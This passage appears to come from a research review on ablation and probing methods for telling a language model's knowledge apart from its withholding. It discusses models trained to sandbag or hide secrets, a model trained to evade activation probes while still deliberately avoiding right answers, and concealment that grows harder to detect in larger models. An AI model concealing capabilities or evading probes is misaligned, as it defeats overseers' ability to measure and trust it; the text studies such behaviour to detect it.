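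The recognition direction seems to be fairly general. It was fitted on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it identified the right answers to general-knowledge questions 82% of the time. It is harder to apply to questions that don't come with answer options, so for open trivia questions Dingeto collected several answers from the model itself and used those as the options. On a model trained to underperform, the probe identified the right answer 74% of the time. But a method that used only the text of the answers was right 68% of the time, probably because the right name is usually also the one most closely related to the question.

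The same scores can help to measure withholding. Dingeto subtracts the score of the option the model chose, ŷ, from the highest score:

D = max r(j) − r(ŷ)

D is large if the probe indicates that the model recognises one option but the model chooses another, and small if the model barely recognises any option. It is meant to distinguish concealed answers from honest mistakes, since both appear as wrong answers. On a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, a randomly chosen concealed answer had a higher D than a randomly chosen honest mistake 72% of the time (chance is 50%). A detector that used only the model's behaviour reached 65%.

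That advantage is modest, and on one of two models that other researchers built, the outward signs worked about as well as D. Those two models tended to hide answers by giving wrong ones with low confidence, which shows up in their output probabilities. Activations were more useful when a model concealed its answer confidently. In a test on Gemma 2 9B that compared concealed answers with honest ones, the behavioural detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's confidence in its wrong answers rose, while the activation-based detector's score stayed near 0.95.

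### Hiding knowledge and erasing it

In the probability model, concealment raises w₁ and leaves k unchanged, while erasure lowers k. Dingeto tested whether the probe could distinguish the two. On a model that needed a password to answer properly, the probe found the concealed answers 93% of the time. When Dingeto applied an unlearning method called RMU to Gemma 2 9B, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. Results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B were similar under two unlearning methods. For Zephyr 7B the drop was smaller, from 0.91 to 0.46 under one method and 0.51 under the other.

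The effect was only partly specific to the targeted subject. In a run that targeted cybersecurity alone, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. Dingeto correctly describes both subjects as still readable, but losing a quarter of the accuracy on biology and a third on chemistry is too much to ignore. If an ablation had the same side effects, it would be hard to argue that it had spared the model's other knowledge.

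The knowledge was probably not gone, either. RMU misdirects the network's internal representations of the material it is supposed to forget, and the probe depends on those representations. The probe would therefore fail even if the facts were still stored in the weights but no longer appeared in the activations in their usual form. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons in publicly available models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

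Part of this objection doesn't apply to Dingeto's definition of erasure, which requires only that no prompt or trigger brings the knowledge back. The probe's results are consistent with erasure in this sense, but they are weaker evidence about what the weights contain. The same problem arises in testing whether an ablation destroyed a fact. If a probe stops working after the ablation, the fact may be gone, or it may remain in a form the probe wasn't fitted to.

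The clearest demonstration of this is the model that Dingeto trained to defeat the probe while underperforming. At a low strength of evasion training, the probe still found 77% of the concealed answers. At a higher strength it found 34%, compared with 31% for unknown questions. More flexible probes, including a nonlinear one, did no better. Yet without the trigger that restored its normal answers, the model chose the right option only 11% of the time. That is far below chance, so the model must still have been working out which option to avoid, somewhere that none of the probes could detect.

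Dingeto therefore recommends the probe only for models not trained to evade it, which includes most models in ablation studies. The 11% result is still a good reason to use a behavioural measure alongside any probe, because it revealed knowledge that all the probes had missed.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about what a model knows by giving it a secret themselves. Besides the models that know their user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues trained two other kinds. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The other receives prompts that each contain an instruction written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but will not reveal it.

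Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that all three kinds of model had learned them. As with the gender models, each did about as well on a task that required the secret as an original model with the secret in its prompt. Original models without the secret scored at or near chance. Ablation studies could use the same two baselines, because a score of 60% on a knowledge test is hard to interpret without knowing how a model would score with none of the knowledge and with all of it.

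A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the audited model's reply and let that model continue it. With this technique, the auditor was right more than 90% of the time about the user's gender and the coded instruction. Information from the activations also helped, but less. As a control, the researchers took the same information from the original models, and it generally didn't help, so the auditor was probably not relying on something unrelated to the secret.

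The researchers explain that activations gave weaker results because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which is then in the weights but not in the activations. In one of the two chains described earlier, a detector reads the question, so the model can refuse before it retrieves the answer, and a probe may find nothing on a refused prompt even though the model knows the answer. In the other chain, the detector reads the retrieved answer, so the answer must appear in the activations before the refusal. If a probe regularly found nothing on refused prompts but worked when the same model answered, that would be some evidence for a detector that reads the question.

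Purpose-built models can also make a method look better than it is. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on data about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, so methods that read activations worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They were still cautious about their results, because secrets that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out in the network than the ones they had taught.

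### Looking for concealment in unrelated text

All of these methods require the experimenter to know what the model might be hiding. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tried to detect concealment without that knowledge. They made models hide what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy, and then had them write short stories about other things. A classifier learned to distinguish these stories from those of honest models using only the text, not the activations.

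The classifier was right about 98% of the time when the researchers had retrained the model's weights to conceal, but about 63% of the time when they had used a prompt to instruct the model to conceal, where chance is 50%. The retrained models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifier may have been detecting damage from the retraining rather than concealment. An ablation can also damage a model's writing, and a classifier of this kind might then indicate a change in withholding when only the quality of the prose had changed.

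The classifiers became worse at detecting prompted concealment as models grew. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, they did no better than chance, even though they were trained on text from the same model they were tested on. A larger classifier didn't help. Concealment trained into the weights remained easy to detect in every Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These findings concern stories about unrelated subjects, so the activations of large models may still contain signs of concealment. But the findings do suggest that a measure of withholding validated on an 8-billion-parameter model may not work on a much larger one.

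### Whether the model uses what a probe can find

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but researchers running an ablation study also need to know whether the model would use it to answer. Dingeto's evidence that it would comes from the steering experiment described earlier. Adding the recognition direction at a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option about 19% of the time. The effect grew with the amount added, and it also appeared in Microsoft's Phi-4, at 12%.

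Dingeto tested whether the direction simply makes the model more likely to produce a certain letter, such as B, and has nothing to do with recognising an answer. The test added, at the same tokens, the direction that favours the option's letter in the output, and the model never chose the steered option. This is more convincing than the near-perpendicular angle between the two directions, which Dingeto also reports, because it compares their effects on behaviour.

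The experiment still leaves many other explanations open. The model did not choose the steered option more than 80% of the time. Since Dingeto's ablation did not establish that the model needs the recognition direction, the model may normally identify right answers by some other means, with the direction as one influence among several. If so, an ablation could damage the process the model relies on while leaving the direction intact and the probe accurate.

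The best check is whether the ablated model gives correct answers once it stops refusing. If it does, the information was both present and usable. The result is harder to interpret when the model stops refusing but answers incorrectly while a probe still finds the right answers. The model may have switched from refusing to lying, the ablation may have kept stored information from reaching the output, or the probe may be finding information that the model never used. An experimenter could test for lying by checking whether the model scores below chance on multiple-choice questions. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, and until someone does so, the probe's success is not enough to show that the model kept usable knowledge.

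### How reliable the newer tools are

Probes detect only what their designers chose to look for, but newer tools produce open-ended descriptions of what an activation contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A better reconstruction means that the description captured more of the activation. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

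The descriptions can still be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims which recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The descriptions are most often wrong about specifics, which is a serious limitation for ablation studies because they usually test for a specific fact, such as a name or a date.

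The researchers also wanted to use the tool to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They had no way to check the model's beliefs, so they varied the situation. Descriptions mentioned a suspicion of testing more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers had rewritten the tests to be more realistic. Someone studying knowledge could similarly include questions about invented people, whose answers no model can know, and check that the measure falls to its baseline on them.

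Other tools list individual words that an activation seems to represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of these partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and by filtering out spurious words afterwards. Experimenters should choose such filters before the ablation, because otherwise they could easily keep adjusting them until the knowledge appeared to survive.

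Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers worry about losing the ability to monitor models through their outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey therefore thinks it is more urgent to improve and test tools that inspect activations directly. Testing such a tool is easier in an ablation experiment than when monitoring a model in use, because the experimenter knows the answers to the test questions and can measure how often the tool is wrong.

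## Carrying out the ablation and its controls

When researchers disable an attention head, the later layers still read whatever stands in place of its output. An ablation therefore involves two choices: which component to disable, and what to substitute for it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common substitutes:

- zero (zero ablation)
- the component's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation)
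- its output on a randomly drawn prompt (resample ablation)
- its output on a matched prompt that lacks the feature of interest (counterfactual ablation)

These can have very different effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them all on one scale. Let a be the component's output on the original prompt, a′ its output on the matched prompt, and m the midpoint between the two. Substituting a value s then gives a dose of:

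λ = 2(s − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the output it would have on the other prompt. The table shows this for an invented head that outputs 10 on sensitive questions and 2 on harmless ones.

| Substitute | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Average over sensitive questions only | 10 | 1 |
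| Average over equal numbers of both kinds | 6 | 0 |
| Output on the matched harmless question | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Replacing the head's output with the average does nothing, because the average still signals a sensitive question. Setting the output to zero shifts it further than any harmless question would. If the refusals stopped under zero ablation, the reason might be that the zeroed output falsely signaled a harmless question.

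Li and Janson call this spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried. To separate the two, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. Every constant deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as a resampled value. Most of the damage from these standard methods therefore came from spoofing.

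The best constant would also make a good test of withholding. An experimenter would choose it to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to normal on a mixture of sensitive and harmless questions. If the model stopped refusing anyway, the choice of constant would be an unlikely cause.

### Removing a direction

The formula for ablating a direction, introduced earlier, is h′ = h − α(h · v)v, where v has length one. Taking the product of both sides with v shows what happens along the line:

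h′ · v = h · v − α(h · v)(v · v) = (1 − α)(h · v)

The last step uses v · v = 1. Readings along directions at right angles to v stay the same at that point in the network, as shown earlier.

| α | What remains along v |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The original amount, with the opposite sign |
| 8 | Seven times the original amount, with the opposite sign |

Only α = 1 is a lesion. It makes the reading along v zero for every prompt, so the next layer can't use that direction to tell a sensitive question from a harmless one. At α = 2 or α = 8, the information is still there, because dividing by 1 − α recovers the original reading. If sensitive questions have positive readings, α = 8 gives them large negative ones, and later layers may treat them as extremely harmless. This is steering. The lowest strength Frank tried on Qwen3-8B was 2, so all of those experiments were steering too.

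Even α = 1 can spoof. If readings along v are normally 10 or 2, zero is not neutral. An experimenter can instead set every reading to an average value μ:

h′ = h − (h · v − μ)v

This deletes just as much information and keeps the activation closer to its usual range. Later layers may write along v again, so the reading is worth measuring there too.

### Random and unrelated directions

A large enough disturbance of any kind might stop a model from refusing, so the first control is to disturb the model equally in some other direction. The experimenter has to match the size of the change itself, because the same α can produce changes of very different sizes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. If its component along v is a quarter of its length, the same α changes the activation sixteen times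 as much along v as along the random direction.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, provides a good model for such controls, although the experiments involved steering and not ablation. Raj steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal, and compared each direction with three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length
- directions computed from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs
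- random directions scaled to disturb the model's output equally on unrelated prompts

The real directions shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, and all three kinds of control had average effects near zero. The last control is the strictest, because two changes of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

One random direction is too few. In a steering experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and by 7.8 at another. The real directions still had clear effects by comparison, but a shift of that size could have hidden a weaker effect or created an apparent one. If a direction has no special effect, its chance of beating all k random ones is 1/(k + 1), which is a half for one control, a sixth for five and about 5% for twenty. Raj used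 twenty of each kind. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and its main standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which one was the comparison.

Directions with an unrelated meaning are probably a harder test than random ones, since later layers are more likely to respond to them. Frank used a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random direction, and none systematically reduced political refusals.

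### Separate data for choosing and testing

As with probes, the layer and strength that score best out of many will have done so partly by luck, so researchers need to test them on questions they didn't use to choose them. Frank acknowledges that four of the eight Tiananmen prompts used to test an ablation had also helped to select its strength. A replication with separate prompts gave the same result.

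Raj divided the data for each behaviour into three parts. For refusal, Raj used 275 examples to compute the direction, 92 to choose the settings and 91 for the final test, and allowed no further changes after that test. The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the selection data (0.125) and the test data (0.124).

The side effects were less predictable than the changes in behaviour. Raj had also chosen settings that seemed to lower the model's score by no more than one percentage point on each of three ability tests. Of 24 such interventions, 23 still changed the behaviour on new data, but only 9 still met the limit on abilities. With a limit of three points, 48 of 55 passed the behavioural test and 44 passed the ability tests.

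This matters for the five-step argument, which needs withholding to stop and knowledge to survive. The second condition seems more fragile, or at least harder to establish. An intervention passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was above the limit. Suppose an intervention changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy is unchanged, but the interval extends to 1.1 points below zero, so the intervention fails a one-point limit. Raj therefore warns that some of the failures may reflect the sample size. An experimenter who wants to claim that knowledge survived needs enough questions to rule out a loss that would matter, because a small test can easily miss one.

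### Strengths, side effects and restoration

To test whether removing the signal is enough to stop withholding, the experimenter raises α from 0 to 1 and then beyond, measuring withholding and knowledge at each step. If refusals persist at 1 and stop only at 5, removal was not enough and the signal had to be reversed. The same α can disturb one layer slightly and another severely, so Raj compares layers by dividing the size of each change by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

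General-ability tests can show that an intervention has simply broken the model, but a good result on one ability is weak evidence that the others are intact. Raj's interventions with the three-point limit had looked safe on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense. On mathematical word problems, which Raj had not used to choose the interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

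The answer format also matters. Raj had selected some interventions because they increased refusal on multiple-choice questions. They did not increase refusal when the models wrote their own answers, which a language model judge scored at 2.51 out of 4 for refusal with the interventions and 2.62 without them. Steering away from refusal did lower the score, to 2.25. An experimenter making a claim about written answers should therefore test written answers.

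Restoring the component is a further check. If the experimenter puts back the head's original output at every token, the original behaviour must return exactly, and if it doesn't, there is a bug in the code. Restoring the output at only some tokens shows where the model needed it. Researchers can express the result as a recovery fraction:

recovery = (damage before restoring − damage after restoring) / damage before restoring

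A recovery near 1 at the question tokens and near 0 at the answer tokens would mean that the head has its effect while the model processes the question.

### Enough items to estimate a direction

Researchers compute a direction from a limited number of prompt pairs, so they always ablate an estimate. Let δ be the true average difference between sensitive and harmless prompts, and let s be the typical distance of a single pair's difference from δ. The average of n pairs then misses δ by about s/√n. In thousands of dimensions nearly all of this error is at right angles to δ, so the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth is roughly:

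c² = |δ|² / (|δ|² + s²/n)

Ablating the estimated direction multiplies the difference between the two kinds of prompt, measured along the true direction, by 1 − αc². If s is three times as long as δ, eight pairs give a c² of 0.47, so an ablation at α = 1 leaves 53% of the difference, compared with 7% for 120 pairs.

This justifies using an α above 1. With the eight-pair estimate, an α of about 2.1 would bring the difference along the true direction to zero, although it would also disturb other directions. The same reasoning doesn't justify α = 8, which would be right only if c² were 1/8, meaning that the estimate was mostly noise.

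Frank found that small samples can be misleading. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine between the safety and political directions was 0.83 when the safety direction came from eight pairs, which suggested that the two were closely related, but it was 0.06 with 120 pairs. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine rose from −0.11 with eight pairs to 0.93 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions, but the political directions came from only 24. When Frank recomputed them from resampled prompts, the direction for Qwen3-8B was stable in the later layers, with cosines above 0.95, but the one for GLM-4-9B was much less stable, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.80.

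Behavioural tests need enough prompts too. In Frank's first screen, with eight prompts per condition, the model Kimi-K2 refused political questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about the West. With 32 prompts, the difference was 9 points.

### Does damage only subtract?

Neuropsychologists have to assume that an injured brain is a normal one with something missing. The psychologist Max Coltheart, whom Davies quotes, calls this the subtractivity assumption and says that damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". Under this assumption, the undamaged parts keep working as before, as far as the loss allows. A patient can find a new way to do an old task without violating the assumption if the new way uses only parts that were already there.

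Language models satisfy this assumption better than brains do in one respect. An ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the model can't relearn anything or grow new connections. But spoofing and steering break the assumption immediately because they add a signal, and even a clean removal can change what the rest of the network does.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to compensate for lost parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the right next word, but ablating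 it lowers that score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair. The first is that removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, and the network rescales the stream before producing a word, which amplifies what is left. They roughly estimated that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. They advised experimenters to avoid zero ablation, which changes the length most, or to hold the rescaling factor at its original value. The second is cancellation. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. They doubted that any single mechanism explained all self-repair.

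Ahmad and colleagues now argue that cancellation explains most of it. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers varied this signal and measured the contribution E of 81 later units, mostly selected for their links to words such as "true" and "false". Within the natural range of activations, the contribution followed a straight line:

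E = b + γλ

Here λ is the dose, b is a constant for each unit and kind of statement, and γ is the slope. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and for 52 of those it was negative, meaning that the unit counteracted the signal. These 52 units already did this in the intact model, and their effect shrank as the signal weakened. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked. The evidence is good for this task, but it concerns a one-word verdict, and compensation may work differently in longer answers.

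Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe compensating heads as dormant backups. In GPT-2 small, three heads help supply the right name on the name-completion task. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Ablating the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When Ahmad and colleagues studied the same task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests "dormant" is not quite the right word. On either account, the compensating heads existed before the ablation, so Coltheart's assumption still holds.

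The five-step argument is less reliable. Suppose that component C helps the model both to retrieve a fact and to refuse to state it, and that if C is removed, other components can take over retrieval but not refusal. Ablating C will then stop the refusal but leave the model able to retrieve the fact, even though the intact model used C for both.

Gong and colleagues offer a way to check for this. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the original three heads intact and once with them disabled, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead disabled sets of three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the result was not just a response to general damage. In a study of withholding, an experimenter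 could use the same comparison to test whether the model's knowledge depends much more on some other component once C is gone.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

An intervention can also put a network into a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. An unnatural state like this is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can be seriously misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the expected answer.

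In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task in which the model had to choose "he" or "she", two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. This was because the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

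A better check was to hold later neurons within the ranges they take in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect remained. This worked well when individual neurons had left their usual ranges, but it was unreliable in the larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on neurons outside their usual ranges. The figure reached about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but that was in a stress test that barred the intervention from using the directions that mattered most. The danger is probably much smaller for ordinary ablations. It is greater when researchers optimise an intervention to produce the result they want. Liu and Chen found that interventions optimised this way readily exploited the planted pathways.

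### Four kinds of evidence that can come apart

A component can pass most of these checks and still not do what a researcher thinks it does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) tested attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts covered five families of computation (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times), plus factual questions as a control, with 25 prompts in each family. For each model and family, Quirke used zero ablation to find up to five heads whose removal hurt performance on that family more than on any other.

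| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selective necessity | Ablate the heads and compare the damage across families | Clean in 13 of 18 combinations of model and family |
| Decodability | Predict the family from the heads' outputs | Accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93 |
| Reversibility | Restore the original output at the prompt's tokens | Recovery of 0.82 to 1.04 in eight selected cases |
| Transfer | Copy the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | None of those eight cases passed |

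Clock times in Qwen are a case where the tests gave different results. Ablating the five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its original value, compared with about 62% in the most affected of the other families. For the most important head, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while doing so at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. This head may therefore determine which computation the model performs.

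Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The answer to the addition became 3.4 times as probable, but in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the source prompt's answer became 3.8 times as probable. The head was apparently carrying general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

Even the evidence for selective necessity is weaker than a reader might infer from the count of 13. One of the clean results was for dates in Llama, where the ablation reduced the probability of the right answer to 30% of its original value, but also to 49% in another family. Another was for arithmetic in Qwen, where the damage looked specific when Quirke measured probabilities. When Quirke counted wrong answers instead, the ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and 10.0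 on another family.

The failed transfers are also limited evidence. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. To check that the method could detect a transferable state, Quirke added a direction already known to represent a task. This raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The transfer tests also had to override an explicit request, so they may have missed states that would work under easier conditions. Quirke also tested only attention heads, and another part of the network could carry the computation.

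If a model stops refusing certain prompts when an experimenter ablates a head with suitable controls, the model needed that head to refuse them. If the experimenter also shows that knowing doesn't need the head, this is useful evidence that knowing and withholding have distinct components. The ablation doesn't show that the head decides whether to refuse, because the head might keep track of the topic or language of the question, and a later component might make the decision.

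An experimenter could test this by copying the head's output from a refused question into a harmless one that the model normally answers. If the model then refuses, the head may well carry the decision to refuse. But the experimenter should also copy in the head's output from other harmless questions. If these copies cause just as many refusals, the copying itself is probably disrupting the model.

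## Ruling out damage to a single shared resource

Even a well-controlled ablation can appear to separate two abilities that depend on the same resource. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged reading system will fail on them first, and the pattern does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice calls such a pattern a resource artefact, and *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 2011) lists differences in resources among the artefacts that can mislead anyone who draws conclusions about normal minds from single patients.

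On Davies's account, each system has a resource that is reduced by damage to the system, and reducing the resource never improves performance. A performance/resource curve plots performance against the amount of resource, so it can be flat in places but can't fall as the resource grows. Two tasks can have different curves even if one system performs both, and a dissociation between the tasks is a resource artefact if the difference between their curves is enough to explain it.

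*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes three shapes these curves can take. Performance may decline in proportion to the capacity lost, a pattern researchers often assume but which is fairly rare in studies of attention. On a well-practised task, performance stays near its maximum until much of the capacity is gone, then drops sharply. On other tasks it follows an S-shaped curve, where losing up to 30% of capacity makes almost no measurable difference. Scores on knowledge tests in ablation studies probably don't decline in proportion to the capacity lost, because experimenters usually pick questions that the intact model gets right. Scores therefore start near 100%, and the model can lose a lot of capacity before they fall.

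### One signal behind two measures

Suppose that a model registers the topic of a question with a signal of strength s, which is 1 when the model is intact. The model needs this signal both to recognise the right answer and to withhold it, but it needs more of the signal to withhold. For instance, a faint indication that a question concerns Tiananmen might be enough for the model to pick the right date from a list, while only a strong one makes it refuse. Let K be the share of questions on which the model recognises the right answer, after a correction for guessing, and let W be the share on which it withholds the answer:

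K(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−12(s − 0.3)))

W(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−12(s − 0.8)))

The two curves have the same S shape. Recognition reaches 50% when s is 0.3, and withholding reaches 50% when s is 0.8.

| Signal strength s | Recognition | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100% | 92% |
| 0.8 | about 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 23% | under 1% |

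An ablation that halves s from 1 to 0.5 cuts withholding from 92% to 3%, while recognition falls only from about 100% to 92%. A single mechanism produces this whole pattern, even though it looks like the result required for the five-step argument. The model might also have separate machinery for reading the signal in recognition and in withholding, but the ablation changed only the signal, so it provides no evidence about that machinery.

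The loss of eight percentage points suggests that recognition also depends on the signal, but with only 20 questions, the ablated model has an 18% chance of recognising every answer.

### Measurements that would expose the artefact

The most direct check is to ablate more. As s falls below 0.5, recognition collapses too, dropping to 3% when the signal is gone. If only withholding needed the ablated component, recognition would stay near 100% even with that component completely removed. Complete removal, which for a direction means an α of 1, is therefore much more informative than partial removal. If recognition survives complete removal, it doesn't need the component, unless other parts of the network have compensated.

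Harder tests of knowledge would also help. Suppose that recalling an answer without a list of options follows the same kind of curve, but with its midpoint at 0.7. Halving s would then cut recall from 97% to 8%. Suppose too that the experimenter used more provocative questions, which put the midpoint of withholding at 0.3. Withholding would fall only from about 100% to 92%. The same ablation would then seem to destroy the model's knowledge and spare its withholding, so the direction of the dissociation depends on the choice of tests. Readers can't rule out damage to a single shared resource if a study reports only an easy test of knowledge and a fragile kind of refusal.

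Another check is to change the scale. Percentages hide losses near 100%, but log-odds do not:

ln(K / (1 − K)) = 12(s − 0.3)

ln(W / (1 − W)) = 12(s − 0.8)

When s falls from 1 to 0.5, both log-odds fall by exactly 6. Measured this way, the ablation damaged recognition and withholding equally, and it looked selective only because the two started at different levels. Real curves may be less tidy, and log-odds are hard to estimate from a test that the model passes almost perfectly. A better measure is how much more probability the model gives the right option than the wrong ones, because this margin can shrink long before the model starts making mistakes.

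Experimenters can also compare the ablation with many other ablations. Bates and colleagues argue that judging whether a patient's pair of scores is unusual requires knowing how the two scores are normally related. If two measures have a correlation of 0.9 across patients, a patient two standard deviations below average on both is within the region that contains 95% of patients. A patient one standard deviation above average on one measure and one below on the other is far outside it. If the measures were uncorrelated, only the first patient would be unusual.

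Bates and colleagues recommend comparing patients with other patients rather than with healthy people, who score near 100% on every test and so can't show how damage affects scores. An intact language model is a poor comparison for the same reason, so an experimenter could instead disable many other components, to different degrees, and measure recognition and withholding each time. If s were the only thing that varied, every ablation that cut withholding to 3% would leave recognition at 92%. An ablation that cut withholding to 3% without reducing recognition would stand out. Bates and colleagues' method assumes a linear relationship between the two measures. S-shaped curves violate that assumption, so the experimenter would need enough ablations to see the shape of the relationship.

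### When a double dissociation has the same weakness

A weak battery can't explain both a car that won't start and a car with a dark dashboard, so a second ablation with the opposite result seems to settle the matter. Whether it does depends on what counts as opposite. Davies gives two definitions, both based on Shallice's work:

- **DD1:** patient A does significantly better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does significantly better on Task II than on Task I.
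- **DD2:** patient A does significantly better than patient B on Task I, and patient B does significantly better than patient A on Task II.

DD1 compares each patient's two scores with each other, and DD2 compares the patients. Damage to a single system can produce DD1. Bates and colleagues imagine two patients who differ only in how much of a single capacity they have left, 75% for one and 30% for the other. Let performance on Task II equal the remaining capacity, r, and let performance on Task I follow an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at half capacity, 1 / (1 + exp(−12(r − 0.5))).

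| | Capacity left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| Patient B | 30% | 8% | 30% |

Patient A scores higher on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does the reverse, so with enough trials the pair meets DD1. But B scores lower than A on both tasks, so the pair fails DD2. If Task I were recognition and Task II were withholding, the two rows could describe a mild and a severe ablation of the same component. An experimenter who compared scores only within each row might report a double dissociation.

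Davies points out that requiring each patient's better score to be normal and the worse one to be impaired doesn't quite rule out a single system. Suppose scores of 80 or more count as normal. Patient A scores 98 on Task I and 79 on Task II, and patient B scores 30 and 81. Each patient has one normal score and one impaired score, with a large gap between them, but the difference between 79 and 81 could easily be noise. A single system could produce these scores if performance on Task II stayed at about 80 for both degrees of damage while performance on Task I fell from 98 to 30.

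DD2 does rule out damage to a single shared resource. If patient A really does better than patient B on Task I, A must have more of the resource left, because performance never improves as the resource shrinks. A must then do at least as well as B on Task II, but DD2 requires B to do better. A double dissociation is called a crossover when the same pair of patients meets both DD1 and DD2.

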